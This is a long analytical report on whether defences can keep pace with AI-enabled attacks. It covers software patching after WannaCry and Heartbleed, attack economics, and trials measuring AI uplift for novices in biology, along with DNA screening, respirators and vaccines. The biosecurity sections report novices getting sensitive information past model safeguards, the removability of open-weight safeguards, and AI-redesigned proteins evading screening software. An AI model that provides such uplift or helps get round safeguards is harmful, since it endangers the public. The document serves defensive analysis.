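Microsoft released a fix for a serious Windows flaw on 14 March 2017. On 12 May, 59 days later, a program called WannaCry used the flaw to spread by itself between computers, locking files and demanding a ransom. It hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries.

WannaCry's makers used a ready-made attack tool, so they didn't need to find the flaw or work out how to exploit it. Trend Micro's *Putting the Eternal in EternalBlue* describes how a criminal group had leaked the tool, which it had reportedly stolen from the US National Security Agency. The leak gave everyone free access to an ability that had belonged to one of the world's best-funded hacking organisations.

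The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) describes how badly the attack hit England's National Health Service (NHS). WannaCry locked staff at 34 of the 236 hospital and other health trusts out of their devices. Another 46 trusts reported disruption, in some cases because they had switched off their systems as a precaution. The attack also infected 595 GP practices, and the NHS estimated that it cancelled more than 19,000 appointments. The disruption could have been worse if a security researcher hadn't found a way to stop WannaCry that evening.

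In March and again in April, NHS Digital, the service's technology agency, had told trusts to install the patch. Before the attack it had inspected security at 88 trusts, and every one had failed, but it had no power to make them fix anything. Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so the NHS could have protected them without buying new ones. The National Audit Office found no clear link between infection and the quality of a trust's leadership.

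The tail was shorter than Heartbleed's. *EternalBlue 5 years after WannaCry and NotPetya* (Kopriva, 2022) found only 5,565 vulnerable machines directly on the internet as of July 2022. Some were probably decoys that researchers set up to study attackers. The count leaves out machines behind a firewall, which WannaCry could still reach once it had infected another computer on the same network.

### Encrypted websites and chip cards took years

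Installing a patch can take minutes. Some hardening is much slower because thousands of organisations have to change how they work or buy new equipment.

In 2010, many websites encrypted the page where people typed their password but not the pages that followed. After someone logged in, their browser identified them to the site with a small piece of data called a cookie. Anyone on the same café Wi-Fi could copy the cookie and use the person's account. That October, Butler and Gallagher (2010) presented *Firesheep*, a free tool that made this easy for people with no technical skill. Esguerra wrote for the Electronic Frontier Foundation that it worked on Facebook, Twitter and several other popular sites. Butler and Gallagher built the tool because companies had ignored the problem for years, although the solution, an encrypted connection called HTTPS, had existed since 1994.

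Firesheep got some companies to act. iTnews' *Twitter now HTTPS by default* reports that Twitter offered encryption as an option the following March and later turned it on for everyone. But most of the web moved slowly. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) puts the encrypted share of Chrome's page loads at 30–45% in 2015 and 95–99% around 2020. Since then it has barely grown. Much of the remainder is pages served by devices on home and office networks, such as a router's settings page, for which certificates are hard to get.

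American payment cards took about as long to harden. The data on a magnetic stripe stays the same, so a thief who copies it can make a working duplicate. A chip produces a new code for each purchase, which makes a copied code useless. But shops had little reason to pay for chip readers while the bank that issued the card usually covered the cost of counterfeits. In October 2015, the card networks moved that cost to whichever side, shop or bank, had failed to adopt chips. Many shops then upgraded. The networks gave petrol stations, whose pumps were expensive to replace, until 2017 and later extended the deadline to 2021. Criminals also turned to online shopping, where a chip doesn't help because the buyer types in the card number.

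### Is a buffer of a few months long enough?

Companies now take longer to fix serious flaws than they did a year ago. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* cites Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, in which the typical organisation faced about 50% more critical flaws than the year before. The time to fix one completely rose from 32 days to 43.

*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) explains the data that Abbasi's employer, the security company Qualys, supplied for that report. The data contain more than a billion records of flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. In 2025, 35% of cases (each case is one flaw on one system) were still open four weeks after the US government had listed the flaw as exploited, up from 27% in 2024. About 9%, or 47 million cases, had no fix in sight. The backlog grew because companies had more to fix, as the number of cases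 had increased almost eightfold in four years. The median time from detecting a flaw to fixing it stayed at nine days.

Abbasi concludes that hiring more people can't close the gap and that companies need automatic repair. Qualys sells security software, so it benefits if companies agree. Its records may also understate the problem, because organisations that pay for security scans probably patch faster than those that don't.

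The cases below measure different things, but together they give an idea of how long each kind of hardening takes.

| Defence | Time | Share protected by then |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed fix, 500 most popular sites | 2 days | All |
| Heartbleed fix, sites in the top million still vulnerable after 2 days | 8 weeks | About 73% |
| Flaws under attack in 2025 | 4 weeks | 65% |
| Flaws in firewalls, routers and similar devices | Up to a year | About 54% |
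| Web encryption after Firesheep | About 5 years | 30–45% of page loads |
| Web encryption after Firesheep | About 10 years | 95–99% of page loads |

The figure for firewalls and routers comes from Verizon's 2025 report, as quoted by SecurityWeek. These devices stand between an organisation's network and the internet, so attackers can reach them easily.

Open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking by four to seven months. Most organisations can install a patch in that time, but few could replace their pumps or control systems. Once attackers have the ability, they may need two days or less to exploit the flaw that each newly published fix reveals, as the Firefox tests showed.

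A longer buffer may do surprisingly little for the long tail. Suppose a share *L* of targets never gets fixed, and half of the others that are still exposed get fixed every *h* days. The share still exposed after *t* days is:

*E = L + (1 − L) × 2^(−t/h)*

With Abbasi's figures, *L* is 9% and *h* is about 15.5 days. Roughly 11% of cases are still open after three months, and 9% after six. On this model, the second three months protect only two more targets per hundred, though real curves are less regular. Extra time helps the remaining 9% only if someone uses it to change who does the patching or to replace what nobody can patch.

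### Who makes up the long tail

A small firm may have no one whose job includes security. The owner of a ten-person plumbing business probably doesn't read security bulletins, and may depend on a contractor who visits when something breaks. Schools and small-town water utilities are often in a similar position, and they have to pay for new software out of the same public budget as teachers or pipes. Hospitals usually have technical staff but, like power companies, often can't stop their equipment to install a fix.

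Other targets stay exposed because their owners don't think of them as computers. Durumeric and colleagues identified 74 kinds of device and software package with the Heartbleed flaw, including printers, security cameras and a payment system for pizza restaurants. Six months after the disclosure, a security expert told Vice that most of the remaining vulnerable systems were such connected devices rather than web servers. Someone who buys a camera has no way of knowing it contains OpenSSL. Even if they find out, the manufacturer may have stopped updating it.

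Hardening can also be slow because the people who maintain the software lack money and staff. Edgescan, a security company, reports that when Heartbleed appeared, OpenSSL received about $2,000 a year in donations and had one full-time employee, although Google, Yahoo and Amazon's customers all relied on it. Large technology companies then agreed to fund it. Thousands of lesser-known projects still depend on one or two volunteers, and because of AI, many of them now receive more reports of flaws than they can handle.

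### Why attackers used to skip small targets

Most people take few security precautions, yet criminals harm only a small fraction of them each year. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Microsoft researchers Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley argue that this is because a criminal who attacks people in large numbers has to make money on average, counting the failures. Some people use their dog's name as a password, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts are worth.

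In *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, Herley develops the argument by distinguishing attacks that cost little more when the number of targets doubles, such as ordinary spam, from attacks whose cost also doubles because each target needs work. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, he points out that a criminal who does this extra work has to spot and choose victims who are worth much more than average.

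Vulnerable people are hard to spot when they are rare. Suppose one person in 10,000 is worth attacking, and a criminal needs one success in 20 attempts to make a profit. The criminal then needs a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among profitable victims as among everyone else. Without one, the cost of failed attempts uses up the gains, and criminals leave most vulnerable people alone.

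AI weakens this protection because it can do the work each target requires. Herley used spear phishing as an example of an attack that doesn't scale, but the AI system that Czybik and colleagues tested wrote personalised emails for about 3 cents each. A model could also read thousands of company websites and pick out the firms most likely to pay. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) simulated disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns based on real cases, and estimated that consumer-grade hardware could handle nearly all of them. The estimate assumes that small models are good enough to run these campaigns, which Puri says nobody has fully proved.

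Criminals still have to turn access into money. Banks can reverse most transfers, so a thief needs someone to receive the stolen money and send it on by a route the bank can't reverse. Each helper is useful only once or twice before the bank catches on. Herley also cites a market in which criminals paid $100 to $180 for a thousand infected computers, or less than 20 cents each. AI doesn't make a hacked laptop more valuable, but ransomware has made it easier to profit from an organisation that can't work without its files, such as a school or a small clinic.

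### When an attack costs $6

Suppose an attacker could take $5,000 from each of 1,000 large firms and $50 from each of 100,000 small ones, and every attack succeeds unless the firm has hardened. At first an attack costs $1,000, so only the large firms are profitable to attack. Over the next two years the large firms harden completely, while the cost of an attack falls 13-fold a year, the average rate at which Roodman found AI prices falling.

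| | At the start | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one attack | $1,000 | About $6 |
| Firms worth attacking | 1,000 large | 100,000 small |
| Taken from each victim | $5,000 | $50 |
| Total taken | $5 million | $5 million |
| Attackers' profit | $4 million | About $4.4 million |

The large firms' spending on security has protected them, but attackers still take as much in total as before, from 100 times as many victims. The small firms become profitable targets after about 14 months, when the cost of an attack drops below $50.

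Small firms can deter attackers without perfect security. If they harden enough that only one attack in ten succeeds, the average attack brings in $5, which is less than it costs. A year later, though, an attack costs only about 46 cents, and the success rate would have to be below 1% for attackers to lose money.

The example exaggerates the danger if some of the attacker's costs have nothing to do with AI. If moving the stolen money accounts for $100 of the original $1,000 and doesn't get cheaper, an attack still costs $105 after two years, and the small firms aren't worth attacking. Banks and police might therefore protect small firms better by making stolen money harder to move than by teaching each firm about security.

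Organisations that offer attackers little profit can still be hit by an attack that spreads indiscriminately. No NHS organisation paid WannaCry's ransom, but the NHS still had to cancel thousands of appointments. A lack of profit also won't deter a hostile government or a vandal who attacks a water utility to cause damage rather than make money.

### Are poorer countries more exposed?

The evidence on patching doesn't show that poorer countries are slower. After Heartbleed, popular sites in different regions became less vulnerable at much the same pace, and sites in North America and Europe were more likely to be vulnerable at the start. In July 2022, the countries with the most machines vulnerable to the method WannaCry used were Russia (742), Taiwan (735), the United States (475), Japan (391) and India (327). But popular sites usually have technical staff wherever they are, and the machine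 counts mostly reflect how many machines each country has, so we can't learn much from either about places like a rural hospital in Malawi.

Poorer countries are probably at a greater disadvantage after an attack. A country with few security engineers may take weeks to restore a hospital's records or a power company's network, which raises *d*, the damage from each successful attack. Its banks may not refund fraud victims, and its police may have no one who can trace a payment. Bernardi and colleagues stress that adaptation depends on institutions with money and technical skill, and a government can't build those institutions during a buffer of a few months.

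A country that is only now building its online banking has the advantage of starting with passkeys, with no old systems to replace. But its banks will face cheap AI attacks from the first day, whereas British and American banks had decades to learn from less capable criminals.

Some hardening spreads to other countries at no extra cost. Gmail's spam filter and Chrome's updates can protect users in Nairobi as well as in New York. Refund rules, emergency repair teams and fraud police don't spread this way. But an open-weight model becomes available everywhere on the same day, so a release that does little harm in a rich country may do much more in a poor one.

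### What shortens the tail

Automatic updates would have protected most of the NHS machines that WannaCry infected. They work because the owner doesn't have to do anything. But one bad update can reach every machine at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers, including some in hospitals. Software makers can limit this risk by sending an update to a few machines first, although that leaves the others exposed for longer.

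Secure defaults can protect people who would never change a setting. In October 2026, Chrome began asking all users for permission before opening an unencrypted public website (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026, *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*). In an earlier trial, the median user saw less than one warning a week. Chrome could do this without annoying users much only because most sites had already switched to encryption, so this kind of default works better late in a transition than at the start.

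A browser maker can also set a deadline for website owners, though nobody has similar power over a water utility's pumps. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), published on 3 December, gives website owners until 15 March 2027 to replace certificates that depend on one older type of key. After that, Chrome will show a full-page warning to visitors of sites that still use them. Few businesses will risk losing Chrome's users, so most will probably comply within those three and a half months.

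Shared services let one team protect many organisations. Two days after Heartbleed was disclosed, more than half of the vulnerable servers were in ten networks, nearly all run by web hosting or cloud companies. About two weeks later, several of the operators patched their servers in bulk, and the vulnerable share of all encrypted servers fell from 4.6% to 2.6% in one day. Their customers didn't have to do anything, but they had been exposed for those two weeks and couldn't fix the problem themselves.

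Even a simple warning can help. Durumeric and colleagues emailed the operators of servers that were still vulnerable after three weeks, in two waves so they could compare operators who had been warned with those who hadn't. The warned operators were 47% more likely to patch. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue for more active help, such as using AI to test the security of schools, hospitals and small businesses, and paying outsiders to report flaws, not only in technology companies' products. They think governments have neglected this work partly because it needs many agencies to cooperate, while restricting a few AI companies is simpler. But a free security test is of limited use to a school that can't pay anyone to fix the flaws it finds.

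Chip cards show that liability can speed up hardening when it falls on whoever can fix the problem. The card networks could tell which side of a payment had failed to upgrade and charge that side automatically. It is harder to decide who should pay when a hacker gets into a hospital through a ten-year-old camera. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, will make manufacturers of connected products provide security updates, normally for at least five years. This should help with new cameras, but it does little for those already installed. Liability would also work poorly for volunteers, who could stop maintaining their software.

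Old devices that can't get updates eventually have to be replaced, but their owners have little reason to pay for a replacement while the old one still works. The British government told NHS trusts in 2014 to plan their move away from Windows XP by the following April, and some were still using it three years later. A hospital that can't afford a new scanner can isolate the old one from the internet. NHS Digital said properly managed firewalls would have kept WannaCry out even where nobody had installed the patch.

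## Can defences against biological misuse keep pace?

Biology is the hardest case for the gap view, partly because a hospital can't keep its patients and staff away from other people for long, whereas it can take an old scanner off the internet if nobody can patch it. A browser company can also send users a fix within days, while a new vaccine has to pass trials, be manufactured and reach clinics. Meanwhile, an infectious agent copies itself and spreads without further effort from the attacker.

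Biological attacks are also so rare that defenders get very little practice, and nobody can measure how well most defences work against them. A long period without attacks doesn't prove much. If the chance of an attack were 26% a year, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none for ten years. The first successful attack could be as bad as the ones Bostrom imagined.

### What an attacker needs besides knowledge

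To make a biological weapon, an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as knowledge. Defenders can restrict access to each of these first three, whatever information an AI model provides. Suppliers can check orders and customers, and laboratories can control who uses their equipment. In the early 1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, yet its attempts at biological attacks failed.

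The attacker's chance of success, *s* in the harm formula, is roughly a product:

*s = k × m × h*

Here *k* is the chance of finding a workable plan, *m* of getting the materials, and *h* of carrying out the laboratory work. Suppose these start at 10%, 90% and 5%, which makes *s* 0.45%. If AI raises *k* to 80%, *s* grows eightfold, to 3.6%. If suppliers then become strict enough to cut *m* to 10%, *s* falls to 0.4%, slightly below its starting value.

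These numbers are invented, but they show why it matters whether AI improves only the plan. A model that also helped with the laboratory work would raise *h*, and more people might try. Guarding supplies doesn't stop someone who already has them. In 2001, letters containing a biological agent killed five people in the United States, and the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, warn that insiders can bypass the checks that stop outsiders.

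### How much AI helps with planning

The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, consists of practical questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong. Chan and colleagues report that the best model at the time answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, while virologists answered 22.1% correctly in their own specialities. But a high score doesn't show that a beginner could use the model's advice.

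Early trials with people found little benefit from access to AI. In 2024, OpenAI gave 50 experts and 50 students questions about creating biological threats. Answers were only slightly better with access to GPT-4, and the difference could have been due to chance.

Results changed with the next generation of models. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's planning trial, people who used Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as people with only the internet, while those who used the smaller Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. Anthropic's later trial of Mythos Preview tested biologists with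 PhDs, who scored 0.64 out of 1 with the model and 0.37 without it, though even their best plans contained flaws.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, ran a broader, computer-based trial. They gave questions and design problems from eight tests to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments, allowing up to 13 hours for the hardest. Novices with access to AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it. They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests with expert scores.

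The models often did better alone than with a novice's help, so the novices weren't using the models' full abilities. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. This is strong evidence that AI raises *k*, at least for problems that someone can solve at a desk.

### What happened when novices went into a laboratory

The largest test of *h* so far is a randomised trial by the research organisation Active Site, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had almost no laboratory experience. Half could use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025 with safety filters switched off, and the rest could use only the internet.

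Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks like those involved in recreating a virus, using a harmless virus. They had no instructions, so they had to work out the method and choose their materials from a long list. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) finished the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

AI did seem to help with some steps. In the AI group, 69% learned to keep human cells alive and growing, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the AI group did so about six days sooner. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range is 0.74 to 2.62 times. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to copy a technique after watching someone do it.

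The trial can't rule out a substantial effect on finishing the whole sequence, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. At the success rate they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the notebooks and AI conversations to see where participants had failed. On one task, 56 people in the AI group appeared to have chosen the right materials, and only 12 of them succeeded. But many of the 56 had ordered both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones, often after bad advice from an AI model. Only 29 had used a combination of materials and a method that could have worked, so the success rate at the bench may have been 41% rather than 21%.

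Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions, so a new trial might find a larger benefit. But practical skill was still a barrier, since 17 of the 29 failed even with the right materials and method. Those 29 may already have been more capable than the others.

Other laboratory evidence is mixed. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten employees without laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a protein. Those who used AI seemed to do better, but ten people are too few to be sure. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the AI Security Institute found that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan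 for recreating a virus with AI as with the internet alone. It also found that novices could succeed at difficult laboratory tasks with AI's help.

In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that society shouldn't rely on inexperience for protection at all. Their team at SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, has about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. They think the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial doesn't settle whether they are right. About 6% of the novices completed all three core tasks in eight weeks with no teacher, a small share that would still be many people if a large number tried. The trial also left out getting the materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the steps into one project, all of which would make a real attempt harder.

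### Trained people, and the slowness of trials

Published laboratory trials have mostly tested novices, but a biologist moving into a neighbouring field may gain more from AI, because someone with training can ask better questions and notice wrong answers. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that Anthropic considered concerning, and Anthropic blocked the chats.

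Trials are also slow compared with AI development. Four new frontier models came out during the Active Site trial, which cost $1.9 million, according to an account by one of its researchers published by METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models. He proposes running such trials about every six months, with companies relying on quicker tests in between. But he accepts that this makes sense only if a company can tighten its safeguards after a bad result. A developer can't do that once it has released a model's weights.

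Even if AI helped a lot, an attack wouldn't be certain. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters said they would expect the chance of a human-caused outbreak to double if a repeat of the wet-lab trial found that AI made success five times as likely. This estimate is a judgement, and many forecasters had overestimated how much AI would help in the original trial.

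### What anyone can download

In 2025, Toner wrote that the adaptation buffer had already begun for models that could help novices create known pathogens. That buffer now seems to have ended, at least for biological knowledge. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam, the American company's open-weight model, with 12 others on four tests of biological knowledge.

| Subject of the test | Expert score | Best open-weight model |
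|---|---|---|
| General molecular biology | 33% | 59% (Kimi K3) |
| Advanced research problems | 14% | 48% (Kimi K3) |
| Practical virology, text questions only | 21% | 56% (GLM-5.2) |
| Laboratory work with human pathogens | 31% | 61% (Beam) |

On the last test, even the weakest of the 13 models scored 48%. The virology questions have changed since 2025, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the best open model now beats experts by a wider margin than the best closed model did then.

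These models differ in how often they refuse. Reflection AI gave them 398 high-risk biology requests, and only three of the 13 refused more than 36%. The strictest, Muse Glimmer, refused 77%. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. CAISI's test measured how often and in how much detail the models answered, but not whether the answers were correct. Users can also remove GLM-5.2's safeguards, as with any open-weight model.

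Reflection AI also asked 20 people without a science background to spend five hours planning how to recreate a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. Seventeen scored zero, and one Kimi user earned about 85% of the Kimi group's points. Reflection AI concludes that neither model offers novices material help, but the trial had no group without AI, so it can't measure how much either model helped. The zeros suggest that a few hours with an open model isn't enough for most beginners to produce such a plan.

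Specialised AI tools are a concern as well as chatbots. They can design proteins and even whole genomes, and researchers have used them to make working viruses that infect bacteria. Chan and colleagues write that nobody has publicly shown an AI-designed new human pathogen. They also cite a survey in which 61.5% of the biological AI tools classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source.

AI can also do some of the work between design and laboratory. *ABC-Bench* (2026) found that leading models match or exceed experts on multi-step biology tasks that involve software. One model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot used to assemble DNA. Robots like this could eventually weaken the protection provided by attackers' lack of manual skill.

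### Checking orders for DNA

Many companies make DNA to order, and they can compare each requested sequence with a database of dangerous ones before making it. If the software finds a match, a specialist checks whether the customer has a legitimate reason for the order. Chan and colleagues see DNA synthesis as the natural place for a safeguard because it turns a design on a computer into a physical molecule.

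DNA suppliers can already screen orders fast enough for everyday business. At least two organisations, SecureDNA and IBBIS, offer free software, so much of the remaining cost is staff time to investigate flagged orders. The main weakness is that some suppliers screen badly or not at all, and a customer turned away by one supplier can try another. In 2024, researchers at MIT reported that 36 of 38 suppliers had filled disguised test orders, which the researchers had placed with the FBI's knowledge. Customers could also avoid screening by making DNA on small benchtop machines, unless manufacturers build screening into them.

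The law has been slower than the software:

- **United States:** The Biden administration planned to make federally funded researchers buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the policy within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Gounder still described gaps in the American rules in September 2026.
- **United Kingdom:** The government published screening guidance in October 2024, but suppliers can choose whether to follow it.
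- **European Union:** In December 2025, the European Commission proposed making screening compulsory as part of a wider law on biotechnology. Parliament and the member states have to agree before such a proposal becomes law.

A rule for publicly funded researchers is also unlikely to apply to terrorists, who are the main concern here. A law that binds every supplier would cover more of these cases.

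### One completed round of repair

Screening software traditionally looks for sequences that resemble known threats. In 2023, researchers at Microsoft began testing whether AI could redesign harmful proteins so that the software no longer recognised them. Bruce Wittmann and colleagues published the results in *Science* in October 2025.

Researchers used AI tools to generate, on computers only, more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 proteins of concern, and ran them through four screening programs. Some of the programs missed many of them. The researchers handled this as they would a serious software flaw, privately warning the developers and suppliers and working with them on a fix before publishing. After the updates, the programs caught on average about 97% of the versions most likely to work as the original protein does.

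About 3% of the protein designs still passed screening. Nobody made the proteins, so it isn't clear how many would have been harmful. An attacker wouldn't know in advance which designs would pass, and 100 orders would set off about 97 alarms. Those alarms would be a strong deterrent if suppliers shared them, but a much weaker one if each supplier only turned the customer away.

This is good evidence for the gap view, because defenders found the weakness first and repaired most of it. They also had less to update than software maintainers do, a few screening programs rather than millions of computers. But screening is detection in Nagaraj and Lee's sense. Better design tools will require more updates, and the next person to find a weakness may not warn anyone.

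### Noticing an outbreak early

With many viruses, infected people shed traces into sewage, sometimes before they feel ill. Testing wastewater can therefore detect an outbreak before hospitals fill up. If infections double every three days, a system that detects an outbreak when one person in 10,000 is infected gives about ten days' more warning than one that detects it at one in 1,000.

The United States has run a national wastewater monitoring programme since 2020. In 2025, the White House proposed cutting its budget from about $125 million a year (less than 40 cents per person) to $25 million. Programmes like this mostly test for particular known viruses, so they could miss a new one.

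Genetic surveillance can avoid this problem by reading all the genetic material in a sample and looking for anything unfamiliar or fast-growing. This is harder and more expensive because most of the material in sewage comes from bacteria and other harmless sources, so laboratories have to read an enormous amount to find traces of a rare virus. Researchers have shown that the method works, but few places use it routinely enough to rely on it as an alarm.

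An alarm saves lives only if officials act on it, so ten extra days of warning help little if a government uses them to argue about whether the signal is real.

### Masks and clean air

A mask doesn't need updating when somebody designs a new virus. An N95 mask filters out at least 95% of very small particles, and a well-sealed reusable respirator can protect its wearer for months with occasional filter changes. Buildings can also protect people who aren't wearing masks by bringing in more outdoor air, filtering recirculated air or using ultraviolet lamps to disable germs.

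Scientists often estimate the chance of catching an airborne disease in a shared room with the Wells–Riley equation:

*P = 1 − e^(−I × q × b × t / Q)*

Here *I* is the number of infectious people in the room, *q* is the rate at which each gives off infectious doses, *b* is how fast a person breathes, *t* is the time spent there and *Q* is the flow of clean air. Suppose the exponent is −0.5 during a long meeting, which gives each person a 39% chance of infection. Doubling the flow of clean air cuts this to 22%. If everyone at risk also wears a respirator that blocks 90% of the particles, the chance falls to about 2.5%.

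These measures don't have to be perfect to stop an epidemic. If each infected person would normally infect three others, cutting transmission by two-thirds is enough to stop the epidemic from growing, because each case then leads to only one more.

At $40 each, respirators for 10 million essential workers would cost $400 million, so cost isn't the main obstacle. But somebody has to buy and store them before an outbreak, because every country will want them once it starts. When Covid-19 reached the United States, the national stockpile held about 1% of the masks that officials expected a severe pandemic to require.

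Clean indoor air takes longer to provide. ASHRAE, an American engineering society, published a standard for reducing airborne infection in buildings in 2023, but most owners don't have to follow it. A new school can include better ventilation at modest cost, while an old one may wait decades for a renovation, so some buildings, like old computers, could remain unprotected long after others are protected. Neither clean air nor masks would do much against an agent that spreads through food, water or insects.

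### Vaccines within 100 days

Britain approved the first widely tested Covid-19 vaccine 326 days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. That was by far the fastest development of a vaccine against a new disease. Since 2021, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international vaccine fund, has led a campaign to cut the time to 100 days.

Better AI would help less than one might expect. Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine two days after the sequence came out, so even an instant design would have saved only two days. Almost all the remaining time went on testing and production. To have a vaccine ready within 100 days, CEPI and its partners want to develop and test prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses in advance, then adapt one when an outbreak begins. This could work well against a relative of a known virus, but it would save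 less time against an unfamiliar pathogen.

A hundred days is also a long time in an epidemic. If cases kept doubling every week, 100 cases would become about two million in that time. The target covers only the time until a vaccine is ready for first use, and factories would still need months to make enough for everyone. The US has also cut some of its preparation. In August 2025, its health department began winding down 22 projects, worth almost $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the kind that Moderna makes.

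### Which defences must anticipate the threat

Some of these defences work only if somebody has prepared for a particular agent or its relatives, while others work against almost anything that spreads in the same way.

| Defence | Must it anticipate a particular agent? | Main obstacle today |
|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA sequences | Yes, or something that works like it | Suppliers that don't screen |
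| Checking who the customer is | No | Insiders and false identities |
| Wastewater tests for listed viruses | Yes | Unlisted viruses |
| Sequencing everything in a sample | No | Cost and limited coverage |
| Respirators | No, if it spreads through air | Small stockpiles |
| Cleaner indoor air | No, if it spreads through air | Slow renovation |
| Vaccines | Yes, at least its family | Trials and factories |

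Defences that don't depend on knowing the agent in advance are the safer investment against AI misuse. Respirators bought in 2027 should still work against an airborne virus that somebody designs with a far better model in 2035, so a government can buy them without predicting which models are coming. Respirators can also slow an epidemic while scientists adapt a vaccine to the agent.

Defences could probably keep pace with much of the danger if governments built them in advance, since most of the technology already exists. So far they haven't. Anyone can download a model that outscores virologists, while DNA screening still has gaps and few countries have enough respirators for their essential workers. For now, much of the protection comes from how hard laboratory work is for beginners, and the best trial of that barrier used models now more than a year old.

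## What does adaptation cost the people it protects?

A respirator in a warehouse gets in nobody's way until there is an outbreak. Many defences against fraud and automated abuse cost people something every day, because they check everyone in order to stop a few. The harm formula leaves this out. A fuller account adds what defences cost legitimate users:

*T = N × s × d + M × c*

Here *M* is the number of legitimate logins, payments, calls or submissions, and *c* is the average burden that defences add to each one, in time, mistakes or lost trust. *M* is usually far larger than *N*, the number of attacks, so even a tiny *c* can matter.

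Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year to break into a shop's customer accounts. If 10% succeed and each success costs $100, the total loss is $10,000. A new login step that halves the success rate saves $5,000. But if customers log in a million times a year and the step takes ten seconds, they spend almost 2,800 hours a year on it. At $15 an hour, that time is worth about $42,000, so the step leaves customers worse off even though it halves the number of break-ins.

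### Six seconds at a time

Websites use CAPTCHAs, small puzzles such as picking out the photographs that contain a bus, to keep out automated programs (bots). Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023) had 1,400 people solve a total of 14,000 CAPTCHAs and compared their results with those of published bot attacks in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*.

| Type of CAPTCHA | Time, people | Accuracy, people | Time, bots | Accuracy, bots |
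|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticking a box | 3.1–4.9 seconds | 71–85% | 1.4 seconds | 100% |
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 seconds | 50–84% | Under 1 second | 99.8% |
| Choosing images (reCAPTCHA) | 15–26 seconds | 81% | 17.5 seconds | 85% |
| Choosing images (hCAPTCHA) | 18–32 seconds | 71–81% | 14.9 seconds | 98% |

Bots were more accurate at all four, and AI has improved a great deal since. A CAPTCHA can still stop a crude bot whose owner won't pay for a solver, but it does little against a determined attacker.

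Older people took longer to solve CAPTCHAs. Solving times rose by an average of 0.09 seconds per year of age, so a 70-year-old would need about 4.5 seconds longer than a 20-year-old. In a follow-up study, 30% of participants who started gave up before the end, even though they would have been paid for finishing. Those whose task looked like opening an account were more than twice as likely to give up as those who knew they were there to solve CAPTCHAs. A shop may lose more money from customers who give up than it would have lost to bots.

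*Dazed & Confused* (2023) estimates that people have spent 819 million hours on 512 billion sessions with one version of Google's reCAPTCHA, or just under six seconds per session. It values this unpaid time at $6.1 billion and recommends that websites stop using the system. The dollar figure is only a rough guide, since few people would have spent those six seconds earning money.

### When it makes sense to ignore security advice

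Security experts often blame users for ignoring advice. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that the users were usually right. Advice is worth following only if:

*cost of following it < Δp × H*

Here *Δp* is how much the advice lowers a person's yearly chance of becoming a victim, and *H* is the harm to a victim. Herley's example is an attack that hits 1% of users a year and takes each victim ten hours to clear up. That averages six minutes per user per year, or about one second a day. If users spend longer than that each day following the advice, they lose more time than the attack would have taken, even if the advice works perfectly.

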